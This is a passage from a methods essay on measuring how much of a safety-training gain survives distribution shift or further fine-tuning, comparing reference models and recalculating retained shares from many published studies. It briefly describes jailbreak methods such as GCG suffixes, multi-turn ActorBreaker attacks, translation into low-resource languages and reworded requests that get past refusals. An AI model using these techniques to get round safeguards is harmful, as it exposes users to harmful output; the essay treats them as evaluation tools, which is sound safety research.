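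The two advantages are useful for different decisions. A researcher who wants to know whether the staged method teaches safety better than standard DPO learns more from the edited models, because they leave enough room for the methods to differ. A developer considering the staged method for a model that already refuses nearly everything should expect an advantage closer to 0.7 points on these tests.

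Harder tests could restore some of the headroom without any editing. In the main experiments, five kinds of jailbreak attack succeeded 37.4% of the time after standard DPO and 20.9% after the staged method. The repeat with ordinary releases covers only the three sets of direct requests, so it is unknown how much the staged method would help those models against attacks.

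## Earlier checkpoints and matched control runs as the zero point

Developers build helpful-only models separately from the model under study, so the two can differ in ways that have little to do with safety. An earlier checkpoint avoids this because it is the same model earlier in training. A matched control run shows what that checkpoint would have become with the same amount of further training but no safety data.

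### What an earlier checkpoint leaves in

Subtracting a checkpoint's score removes all the safety the model had learned by that point.

Suppose a chat model already refuses 85% of harmful requests in distribution and 55% under shift, and another round of safety training raises these rates to the 90% and 60% of the running example. With the earlier chat model as the reference, the gain is 5 points on each test, so the retained share is 1.00. With a reference model that refuses nothing, the share is 0.67, which reflects everything the model has learned about refusing. The 1.00 reflects only the last round of training. A developer deciding whether to repeat that round needs the 1.00, but it would mislead anyone asking how well the model's safety as a whole carries over.

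A post-training checkpoint is easy to compare with the finished model because both accept the same chat template. Latif and colleagues had to test the Olmo 3 base model with a plain text-completion format and the later checkpoints with their chat templates. The measured gain over the base model therefore includes any effect of the change in format, while the gain from one post-training stage to the next does not.

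However, a checkpoint with instruction tuning but no safety training may not exist, because developers often mix safety examples into the general instruction data used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The instruction data for Olmo 3, for example, include examples from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. To get ordinary instructions to mix with its own safety data, *How I Aligned Your Model* removed the WildGuardMix examples and every reply that opened with a refusal. The Olmo 3 checkpoint from before SFT is a base model, and the one from after SFT has already learned to refuse, so neither shows how an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 would behave without safety training.

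### One model, three earlier checkpoints

Olmo 3 is still one of the best model families for seeing how much the choice of checkpoint matters. Ettinger and colleagues published safety results for the models after SFT, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after the final reinforcement learning (RL). The results cover the safety tests they used during development and four they did not. Their comparison starts at SFT, so it doesn't measure the gain over the base model.

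Latif and colleagues also tested the base model and used one judge model for all stages. They used SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, a set of 1,200 prompts from the industry group MLCommons. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter Instruct models.

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
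| After RL (finished model) | 3.9% | 9.8% |

To turn these into retained shares, we define the safety score as 100 minus the unsafe rate, and use SORRY-Bench as the in-distribution test and AILuminate as the shifted one. This is only an illustration, because neither set is a sample of the training data. The trained model in every row is the finished one.

| Reference model | Gain on SORRY-Bench | Gain on AILuminate | Retained share |
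|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.1 | 25.6 | 0.73 |
| After SFT | −0.9 | −5.0 | 5.56 |
| After DPO | 1.4 | −0.9 | −0.64 |

Only the 0.73 can be read as a share of a gain. The 5.56 is a ratio of two losses. It means that the stages after SFT did more damage on AILuminate than on SORRY-Bench, but a reader who saw it alone might mistake it for very strong generalisation. The −0.64 comes from two changes of about one point in opposite directions.

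Measured from the base model, the SFT stage gained 36.0 points on SORRY-Bench and 30.6 on AILuminate, a share of 0.85. The share then fell to 0.73 over the next two stages, DPO and RL, which reduced the gain by less than one point on SORRY-Bench and by five points on AILuminate. This fall is more informative than either of the odd figures in the table.

Small differences between neighbouring checkpoints can also be noise. Latif and colleagues ran the SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings and got unsafe rates of 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. On SORRY-Bench, the 0.9-point loss between SFT and the finished model is no larger than the difference between those two runs. If the 3.9% result is the reference score, the in-distribution gain is zero and the retained share is undefined. The 5-point loss on AILuminate is much larger than the 0.6-point difference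 between runs on that benchmark.

The choice of judge also matters, and it can change a small difference greatly while changing a large one much less. SORRY-Bench's own judge rates whether an answer fulfils the harmful request. By that measure, the model fulfilled 14.2% of requests after SFT and 24.1% when finished, a loss of 9.9 points instead of the 0.9 under the other judge. The base model fulfilled 55.4%, so the finished model's gain over it was 31.3 points, fairly close to the 35.1 under the other judge.

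A researcher who lacks a checkpoint can't safely estimate its score from the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. Tülu 3, an earlier open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public checkpoints taken after SFT, after DPO and after RL. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) used them to track unintended behaviours that models had learned from the SFT data. The later stages sometimes strengthened these behaviours and sometimes weakened them, but rarely removed them, and the researchers found no consistent pattern. Refusal may be more predictable, but in Olmo 3, RL lowered the unsafe rate on one test and raised it on the other.

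### What a matched control run removes

Even if the reference is a checkpoint from immediately before safety training, the difference in scores includes the effect of training the model for longer. More training can change the safety score by making the model better at understanding requests, changing how it words its replies, or weakening refusals it had already learned.

A matched control run separates out that effect. If C is the checkpoint's score, M the control run's score and T the trained model's score, the gain over the checkpoint splits into two parts:

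T − C = (T − M) + (M − C)

The second bracket is the change that the extra training would have produced anyway. Using the control run as the zero point leaves only T − M.

For example, suppose the checkpoint refuses 30% of harmful requests both in distribution and under shift. Further training on ordinary data alone would lower this to 20% in distribution and 5% under shift. Safety training raises it to 90% in distribution and 60% under shift.

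| Reference model | R_in | R_out | Gain in distribution | Gain under shift | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| Matched control run | 20 | 5 | 70 | 55 | 0.79 |

Under shift, the safety data raised the refusal rate by 30 points and also prevented a loss of 25. Measuring from the checkpoint counts only the 30-point rise, so it understates the safety data's effect on unfamiliar requests. If ordinary training had made the model refuse more often, measuring from the checkpoint would have overstated that effect.

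The right reference model depends on what the developer would do without the safety training. If they could release the earlier checkpoint instead, they should measure the gain against that checkpoint. A developer who plans to train the model further anyway, and is deciding whether to include safety data, should use the matched control run.

Control runs can also isolate the effect of safety data in pretraining, where there is usually no ordinary base model to compare against. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes branches of one pretraining run that differ only in the final portion of their data. One branch finished on web text and another on safety data, and both then went through identical SFT and DPO, repeated with three random seeds. The safety branch came out slightly less capable, and because the later stages were the same, the researchers could attribute the difference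 to the last part of pretraining. They also checked that none of the branches had broken down, since a control that can no longer answer questions would be a poor zero point. Because the branches split near the end, they share most of the pretraining compute.

### Ordinary data is also a choice

A control run needs something in place of the safety data, and "ordinary" training can affect safety a great deal. Latif and colleagues tested five models that had gone straight from the Olmo 3 base model to RL, each with a different kind of task. On SORRY-Bench, where the base model's unsafe rate was 39.0%, the results were:

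| RL tasks | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 10.3% |
| Mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General requests | 55.7% |

None of these models is a matched control for the finished Instruct model, which went through different stages, but they show how much a control's score can depend on its training. The finished model's gain is 6.4 points when measured from the model trained to follow instructions and 51.8 points when measured from the one trained on general requests. Readers therefore need a more specific description of a control than "standard training."

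The best replacement for the safety examples is normally the data the developer would have used without them, with any refusals removed. In a study that removes data instead of adding it, the equivalent control removes examples at random. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, filtered out training examples that damaged safety, trained several small models on the remaining data, and compared them with models trained on the full data and on randomly reduced data.

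The tests on Qwen 3 1.7B measured how often two attacks succeeded. GCG adds an automatically optimised string to a harmful request, and ActorBreaker approaches the harmful subject gradually over several turns of conversation.

| Training data | GCG | ActorBreaker | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 47.7% | 43.0% | 37.2 |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 41.7% | 45.2 |
| Safety filtering | 37.0% | 36.3% | 46.1 |

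Safety filtering reduced the success rate of GCG by 10.7 points and of ActorBreaker by 6.7 compared with the full-data model, and by 15.0 and 5.4 compared with the random-removal model. If GCG were the familiar test and ActorBreaker the shifted one, the share of the gain retained would be 0.63 measured from the full-data model and 0.36 from the random-removal model. The attack scores have margins of error of roughly 1 to 4 points, so part of the difference between the controls may be due to chance.

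The last column shows the purpose of the control more clearly. Instruction following scored 8.9 points higher with safety filtering than with the full data, but random removal produced all but 0.9 points of that gain. The full-data score also varied widely, with a margin of 7.4 points. Without the random control, readers could easily credit the choice of examples with an improvement that may have come from having fewer of them, or from chance.

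Other settings need to match, including the order of the stages and how the researcher picks the final checkpoint. *How I Aligned Your Model* fixed the random seed and reported the last checkpoint of every run, which ruled out picking a checkpoint that favored the safety-trained model. Fixing the seed makes a comparison fairer but does not show how much the result would change with another seed, so repeated runs with different seeds are better when the budget allows.

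### OpenAI's beneficial-trait study

The largest recent experiment of this kind is the OpenAI study of beneficial traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model write realistic conversations that tested them in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user with 50 minutes until a VIP visit wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots to make their lights look brighter. A good answer proposes an alternative to the update, or limits it to a few robots and keeps a way to reverse it.

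These conversations replaced 5% of the trait-trained model's standard RL data. The baseline had the same total amount of RL, all on standard data.

On new conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model 0.607, a gain of 20.1 points. On 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, the trait-trained model scored higher on 44, with a mean gain of 9.1 points. After correction for multiple comparisons, 30 improvements and three losses were statistically significant.

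The runs differed in both their conversations and what the training rewarded, so a further control used the same conversations as the trait-trained model but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. On ten representative evaluations, this control showed no significant improvement over the baseline, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. The reward therefore mattered more than exposure to the conversations.

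Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a version whose 5% contained only conversations about health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by a mean of 11.3 points. This makes it less likely that the main result came from topic overlap between the training and test data.

A matched control shows that the safety data caused a difference, but not what kind. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, so some of its higher scores could have come from refusing more. On requests that neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by a mean of 11 points. In everyday conversations, its refusal rate nearly doubled, from 1.5% to 2.7%, though the absolute increase was small.

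One experiment in the same study used an earlier checkpoint instead, and its result is harder to interpret. The researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model and the checkpoint from before RL on bad medical advice to see whether their good behaviour would last. On three tests of broader alignment, the earlier checkpoint lost 27 to 46 points and the trait-trained model lost 7 to 16.

That result is weaker evidence that trait training lasts than it looks, because the trait-trained model had also been through a large amount of standard RL and the earlier checkpoint had not. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that heavy RL of any kind might make behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning their compute-matched baseline on the same bad advice would separate the effect of trait training from the effect of heavy RL.

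### Why 9.1 divided by 20.1 is not a retained share

A point on one test doesn't necessarily represent the same amount of improvement as a point on another. Dividing the mean gain on the independent evaluations by the gain on the trait test gives 45%, but this doesn't show that 45% of the improvement survived the shift. The choice of reference model doesn't cause this problem, since both gains use the same matched control as the zero point.

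The trait score is an average grade against written criteria. The 53 evaluations have their own tasks, graders and scales. Some measure how often a model cheats on programming tasks, and others measure the quality of medical answers or how often a model deceives a user. Even when every score is expressed as a number between 0 and 1, the same number means different things on different measures.

Comparing gains in points can be misleading, as two results from the health-only model show. On a set of questions about alignment, it scored 0.983 and the baseline 0.940. On coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, it scored 0.400 and the baseline 0.136. The coding gain is about six times as large in points (26.4 against 4.3). But the baseline had only 6.0 points left to gain on the alignment questions, and the health-only model gained 72% of them, compared with 31% of the 86.4 points available in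 coding. Neither comparison is obviously right.

The average also depends on which evaluations go into it. Sixteen of the 53 use data derived from real user traffic, and the mean gain on those was 3.6 points. Dividing that by the in-distribution gain of 20.1 gives 0.18, compared with 0.45 for all 53.

A researcher could get a valid retained share by training on health conversations alone, then scoring new conversations about health and about law with the same grader and trait criteria. Without both tests, the 44 improvements out of 53 are better evidence of generalisation than any single percentage.

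### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

Plaut keeps the test the same and changes only the training, so the scores share a scale. The result concerns survival through further training rather than distribution shift, but the study is one of the few that explicitly defines and defends its zero point, and it publishes enough scores for readers to try a different one.

Most of the requests in ToolEmu, the study's set of tasks with simulated tools, are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the model to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. Afterwards, it asked the user for the dose. Refusing can also be unsafe, as in a task that asks the model to send firefighters to a burning building.

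To create training data, Plaut ran 27 model versions on all 144 tasks, producing 3,888 attempts. Two judge models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut then paired attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points, and used DPO to train models towards the higher-scoring attempt in each pair.

The starting points, which Plaut calls source models, were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. Their developers had already given all four safety training, but they scored poorly on this test. Each model was trained on 72 tasks and tested on the other 72, using three random splits. The judge whose scores had supplied the training pairs never graded the resulting model, so a model could not do well just by learning that judge's preferences. Plaut also tried two values of β in DPO, 0.05 and 0.1.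 The lower value lets a model move further from its anchor.

With S, H and S,H again standing for training on safety, on helpfulness, and on safety then helpfulness, a rearrangement of the persistence formula shows what drives it:

persistence = (S,H − H) / (S − H) = 1 − (S − S,H) / (S − H)

The last fraction is the safety lost in the second round divided by the distance between the safety-trained model and the zero point. The average was 0.84 for both values of β, so helpfulness training removed about 16% of the gain. A repeat with more trainable parameters gave averages of 0.80 and 0.92.

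Plaut rejected the source model as the zero point because it is a product of its developer's decisions, and chose H instead as the opposite extreme from S. With H as the zero point, persistence would show how far the second round moved the model relative to the furthest it could have moved it.

H also works as a partial control run. It starts from the same source model as S and trains in the same way for one round, but with different preferences. It isn't fully matched to S,H, which has had two rounds of training.

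### Recalculating persistence from other zero points

The last two columns below show how much the choice of reference model mattered. They are recalculated from Plaut's published scores, after averaging the two judges' scores, and do not appear in the paper.

| Model | β | Published (H as zero) | Source model as zero | Source before, H after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
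| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| NeMo 12B | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| NeMo 12B | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Phi 4 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Phi 4 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Replacing H with the source model as the zero point changes the results very little. The largest change is for NeMo at a β of 0.1. Its average safety scores were 1.375 for the source model, 1.505 for H, 2.25 for S and 1.98 for S,H. The published calculation is (1.98 − 1.505) / (2.25 − 1.505), or 0.64. With the source model as zero, it becomes (1.98 − 1.375) / (2.25 − 1.375), or 0.69. This difference of 0.05 is small compared with the published figure's confidence interval, which runs from 0.50 to 0.78.

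The change is small because the two candidates' scores differ little compared with the gain from safety training. On average, H was 0.12 points safer than the source model on the 3-point scale, while safety training raised the source model's score by 0.94 points.

Averaged over the two judges, the helpfulness-trained model (H) was slightly safer than its source in all eight rows, so it was not the unsafe extreme that Plaut describes. H was 0.23 points safer among models graded by Qwen 3 32B, but the difference was only 0.01 among those graded by GPT-5 mini. The two judges graded models trained on different data, so it isn't clear whether the training or the grading was responsible.

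H was no more helpful than the source model either. Both averaged about 2.2 out of 3, perhaps because the original developers had already trained the source models to be helpful. Safety training lowered helpfulness by 0.63 points, and the following round of helpfulness training restored only 0.14. Plaut doubts, but does not rule out, that safety appeared to persist because the helpfulness training was generally ineffective. These averages give that explanation some support. A stronger second round might have removed more of the safety gain.

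Plaut rules out the simpler explanation that DPO protected the safety gain by keeping S,H close to S. DPO also kept S close to the source model in the same way, and the first round still produced a much larger change than the second.

The last column of the table uses two zero points. Before helpfulness training, the natural comparison for S is the source model, which has had neither kind of training from Plaut. After helpfulness training, the comparison for S,H is H, which has had the helpfulness training but not the safety training. The calculation is:

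(S,H − H) / (S − source)

This is the retained-share formula from the first section, with further training in place of a shifted test. R_in comes from the source model and R_out comes from H. The formula measures how much of the safety-trained model's lead over a counterpart without safety training remains after both have trained on helpfulness.

On this measure the average falls to 0.73. The safety-trained models led their counterparts by 0.94 points after safety training and by 0.68 after helpfulness training. About half of the lost lead came from the safety-trained models becoming less safe, and the rest from their counterparts becoming safer. Plaut's formula counts only the safety-trained models' decline as a loss.

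To predict how safe a safety-trained model will be after helpfulness training, we need the fall in its own score, so Plaut's figure or the one based on the source model is more suitable. The 0.73 is better for deciding whether the earlier safety training was worth doing, because the model would have had some of its eventual safety without that training. But the 0.73 relies more heavily on H being safer than the source model, and the two sets of grades disagree on whether it is.

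### Survival without a zero point

In the chat experiments by Zhang and colleagues, further fine-tuning on ordinary data raised their Mistral model's rate of harmful answers from 10.5% to 70.1%. This seems to contradict Plaut, but the results include no score from before safety training, so we can't calculate what share of the safety gain survived and compare it with Plaut's 0.84. If a model without safety training had given harmful answers 90% of the time both before and after the further fine-tuning, the surviving share would be (90 − 70.1) / (90 − 10.5), or 0.25. At 80%, it would be 0.14.

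The experiments do include a different comparison. The 10.5% model was trained on safe answers that explained what was harmful about each request. Another version was trained on "hard" refusals, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 23.9% to 86.5% after the ordinary fine-tuning. Measured against that version, training on explanatory answers lowered the rate by 13.3 points before the fine-tuning and 16.4 points after it, so the surviving share of the gain was 1.23.

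The advantage of explanatory answers over hard refusals therefore survived in full, even though the model trained on explanatory answers went on to answer most harmful requests. Both models had safety training, so subtracting one's result from the other's removes any effect the two kinds of training shared, including most of the safety that both models lost.

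## How the reference model's own refusals change under shift

A reference model inflates the retained share if its refusals mostly disappear under shift, and deflates it if they carry over better than the trained model's. Which happens depends on the kind of shift, and often on the particular language or task.

### Refusals in other languages

Most of the evidence concerns language, since researchers can translate harmful requests and leave their content largely unchanged. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety learned in English does not transfer reliably. In one early result it cites, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training, got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

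The loss also varies widely between languages for a single model. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, on harmful requests in five languages. It complied with 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A researcher using it as the reference model would subtract its refusal rate, which is about 75% in Belarusian and 8% in Tajik. If a trained model refused 80% of requests in both languages, its gain would be about 5 points in Belarusian and 72 in Tajik, and the retained share would be 15 times as large for Tajik.

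Reference models also respond differently to the same shift. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) gave six models 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and native speakers scored a sample of the replies. The table uses three of those models in turn as the reference for the running example's trained model, which refuses 90% of requests in distribution and 60% under shift.

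| Reference model | Refuses in English | Refuses in Yoruba | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 1% | 1.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 55% | 0.24 |

The raw ratio is 0.67 in every row. GPT-4o mini and Llama lose almost all their refusals in Yoruba, so nearly all of the trained model's 60% refusal rate counts as a gain. Gemini keeps most of its refusals, so the gain over Gemini is only 5 points.

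### When the reference model does not understand the language

Llama 3.1 8B's lower refusal rate in Yoruba than in English does not by itself show that the model is less safe in Yoruba. In the study by Anyanwu and colleagues, native speakers judged whether each reply was harmful and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. Harmful answers fell from 34% in English to 11% in Yoruba, and replies that showed understanding fell from 82% to 8%. Some replies just repeated the request.

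The direction in which this reference model distorts the retained share therefore depends on the safety score. Suppose the trained model in the running example gives a harmful answer whenever it does not refuse, so that it scores 90 and 60 whether researchers count refusals or replies without harmful content. If they count refusals, Llama scores 21 and 0, and the retained share is 0.87. If they count replies without harmful content, Llama scores 66 and 89, and the share is (60 − 89) / (90 − 66), or −1.21. The second calculation counts failed answers as safe. The scoring instructions in *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of refusals in African languages, label such replies "incidental non-assistance" and rate them low on safety.

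Llama gave harmful answers most often in Nigerian Pidgin, where the rate rose to 46%. The language shares much of its vocabulary with English, and half of Llama's replies showed understanding.

*How I Aligned Your Model* reports a similar pattern for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. Before the study's own safety training, this model gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests in English, 38.6% in Korean and 35.0% in Slovak, but only 4.1% in Welsh and 5.4% in Armenian. The low rates in Welsh and Armenian seem more likely to come from poor answers than from Olmo having learned to refuse better in those languages, although the scores do not separate poor answers from refusals.

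This affects the retained share when the shifted test uses languages that the safety training left out. The table gives average rates of harmful answers before and after that training, excluding English.

| Model | 43 languages in the safety data | 16 languages outside it | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 0.99 |
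| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 0.55 |

All three models end at similar rates. Olmo's share is much lower because it started with fewer harmful answers in the 16 languages, which include Welsh and Armenian. If the in-distribution test is instead English and the shifted score is the average over all 60 languages, the same training's share is (21.5 − 2.9) / (1.3 − 0.3) = 18.6.

Base models can look safest where they are least capable. On MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, the Olmo 3 base model gave harmful answers to 7.0% of requests in English and an average of 2.1% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. More than half of its replies ran until they hit the length limit. After safety training, the rates were 0.0% and 2.3%. The retained share was therefore −0.03, which would suggest the training achieved nothing in the three low-resource languages.

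A model can understand one of these languages and still fail to refuse harmful requests in it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. Here the inflated share reflects a real lack of refusals, which safety training could correct.

A reference model can also refuse indiscriminately in an unfamiliar language. The models in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) refused an average of 43.9% of harmful requests and 9.9% of harmless ones in six low-resource languages. Without Yoruba, the first average stays the same but the second falls to 6.5%, which implies that the models refused about 27% of harmless requests in Yoruba. A researcher who saw only the 43.9% would subtract the same amount in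 Yoruba as in the other languages, although more of the Yoruba refusals probably had little to do with harm.

### A retained share for each language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, publish enough scores to calculate the share of the safety training gain that survives in eleven languages. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone else had abliterated, meaning edited to suppress its refusals. They trained it with DPO on 2,889 English examples, each pairing a refusal with a harmful answer, and tested it on 1,400 harmful requests per language.

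English is the in-distribution test here, and the safety score is 100 minus the percentage of harmful answers. For German the calculation is:

(26.18 − 1.67) / (74.71 − 0.94) = 24.51 / 73.77 = 0.33

The table gives the results for English and six of the other languages.

| Test language | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Gain in points | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 73.8 | (in distribution) |
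| Polish | 79.0% | 2.0% | 76.9 | 1.04 |
| Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 73.0 | 0.99 |
| Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 56.1 | 0.76 |
| Latvian | 53.9% | 6.2% | 47.7 | 0.65 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9% | 3.4% | 38.5 | 0.52 |
| German | 26.2% | 1.7% | 24.5 | 0.33 |

The trained model is almost as safe in German as in English, with a raw ratio of 0.99. The share is only 0.33 because the abliterated model already gave few harmful answers in German. Even if the trained model had given no harmful answers in German, the share could not have exceeded 0.35.

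Krasnodębska and colleagues had language models write the requests separately in each language, so part of the reason may be that the German set is easier to answer safely. An abliterated 70-billion-parameter Llama also gave fewer harmful answers in German than in English, 49.8% against 81.1%.

After the same English training, that larger model gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 1.4% in German. Its retained share is nevertheless higher in Slovenian (0.66) than in German (0.60), so anyone using the share to decide where the model needs more safety work would wrongly choose German.

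Reversing the direction of the shift has a similar effect. When the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on Latvian alone, harmful answers fell from 53.9% to 8.1% in Latvian and from 74.7% to 35.0% in English, so the share of the gain that survived was 0.87. The share from English to Latvian was only 0.65, yet the model trained on English was far safer on its shifted test, with 6.2% harmful answers compared with 35.0%. The abliterated model was less safe in English than in Latvian, so it had more room to improve in English.

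The ordinary Instruct version of the smaller model would be a poor baseline for this calculation. It gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests in English and 33.7% in Slovenian. The English-trained model's rate is 0.3 percentage points higher in English and 31.6 points lower in Slovenian, so measured from this baseline there is no in-distribution gain in English that could carry over to Slovenian.

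### Tasks with tools

A reference model's good record in chat is a poor guide to how it will behave when it can take actions. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models on ToolEmu before training them further, and all of them did poorly on safety. On the scale from 0 to 3, their average safety scores ranged from 1.23 to 1.80 with one judge model and from 0.90 to 1.42 with the other. (The 19 count compressed copies of a model separately, as well as the same model run with and without extended reasoning.)

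Most of the models acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Some proprietary models did better; GPT-5, for instance, scored 2.62 and 2.28 with the two judges.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of the English chat requests in the study by Krasnodębska and colleagues, but its ToolEmu scores were 1.39 and 0.90. If it is the reference model, further safety training has almost no room to improve the result on that chat test, but more than half of the scale to gain on the agent tasks. The gain could therefore be much larger with tools than in chat, even if the finished model remained less safe with tools.

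These two results cannot supply R_in and R_out, however, because the chat test counts harmful answers, while ToolEmu scores risky actions, not refusals. A total refusal usually scores 3 on ToolEmu, but so does gathering information and then completing the task safely. A model could therefore keep every refusal it had learned in chat and still score badly on the agent tasks.

The low scores also don't show that the developers' safety training had no effect on agent tasks. Showing that would require scores for the same models without the training, and those scores might have been even lower.

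Inability may also protect a model less here than in an unfamiliar language. Plaut reports that a failed attempt to complete a task unsafely typically scores 0 or 1. The least helpful open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, was also among the least safe, at 1.23 and 1.03. A base model that never produced a valid action might still score well, because the judge's instructions give full marks when a model takes no risky action.

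A better comparison tests the same hazards in both formats and scores them the same way. Sun and colleagues did this in their robot study, where refusals fell from 73% in text to 19% with camera images and robot control. If further training raised those rates to 90% and 60%, the retained share would be (60 − 19) / (90 − 73), or 2.41.

When a task involves outside material, changing the language can instead make harmful answers less common. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested models that answered harmful requests with the help of retrieved web pages. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the average harm rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in four lower-resource languages. The paper warns that such a fall can overstate safety where a model understands or writes the language poorly.

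### Reworded requests

Rewording harmful requests can weaken the reference model's refusals while leaving the trained model's intact. *How I Aligned Your Model* tested models on harmful requests with and without added text designed to bypass refusals. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, averaged across languages, before and after the study's safety training.

| Model | Plain requests | Reworded requests | Retained share |
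|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 22.3% → 1.0% | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 24.6% → 0.5% | 1.73 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 31.8% → 0.2% | 3.55 |

The trained models are about equally safe on plain and reworded requests, and their raw ratios are all between 1.01 and 1.02. The shares differ mainly because rewording tripled the starting Apertus model's rate of harmful answers but barely changed the starting Olmo model's. These figures illustrate the effect of the reference score better than they measure generalisation, since the safety data contained similar rewordings. The reworded test also used requests adapted to local cultures, while the plain test used direct translations.

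Ordinary paraphrases have a much smaller effect. On one of the study's two test sets, they made all seven leading models give harmful answers more often, by at most 3.7 points, but they did not do so on the other. Maddula found that small models often fail to understand encoded requests, so encoding can have the opposite effect from persuasive rewording.

### Comparing shares across shifts

A single reference model can inflate the share in one language and deflate it in another. Miao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with standard DPO and tested it on MultiJail before and after. Treating English as the in-distribution test gives these results:

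| Test language | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Raw ratio | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.6% | 6.4% | | (in distribution) |
| Chinese | 20.3% | 3.2% | 1.03 | 2.08 |
| Bengali | 49.5% | 22.9% | 0.82 | 3.23 |
| Korean | 52.4% | 15.9% | 0.90 | 4.43 |
| Swahili | 37.8% | 37.1% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The reference model inflates the share for the first three shifted languages and deflates it for Swahili. Even the Swahili result depends on which requests are used. On a translated version of AdvBench, the same training reduced harmful answers from 1.5% to 0.8% in English and from 48.6% to 18.2% in Swahili, which gives a share of about 39.

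Two low shares can also have opposite causes. In Swahili on MultiJail, the reference model gave harmful answers to more than a third of the requests, and the training barely reduced that rate. In the German results from Krasnodębska and colleagues, the share was low because the reference model was already fairly safe, and the training removed nearly all the remaining harmful answers. A reader who sees only 0.08 and 0.33 cannot tell these cases apart. Shares for different shifts are comparable only if the researcher reports R_out for each one.

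## Small denominators, uncertainty and what to report

Two retained shares can differ by chance, because every refusal rate comes from a limited number of test requests. The risk is greatest when the reference model already refuses often, because the in-distribution gain is then small, and dividing by a small, uncertain number gives a very uncertain result.

### How the interval widens

Suppose each test has 200 requests and, as in the running example, the trained model refuses 90% of them in distribution (180) and 60% under shift (120). The table compares five reference models. Each one's refusal rate is the same fraction of the trained model's rate on both tests, so the retained share is 0.67 in every row. Only the 95% interval changes. The method used to calculate this interval produces a range that contains the true value 95% of the time.

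| Reference refuses (in distribution, under shift) | Gains in points | Interval if each model gets different requests | Interval if both models get the same requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 90, 60 | 0.59 to 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| 30%, 20% | 60, 40 | 0.51 to 0.85 | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| 60%, 40% | 30, 20 | 0.33 to 1.10 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| 75%, 50% | 15, 10 | 0.02 to 1.73 | 0.36 to 1.13 |
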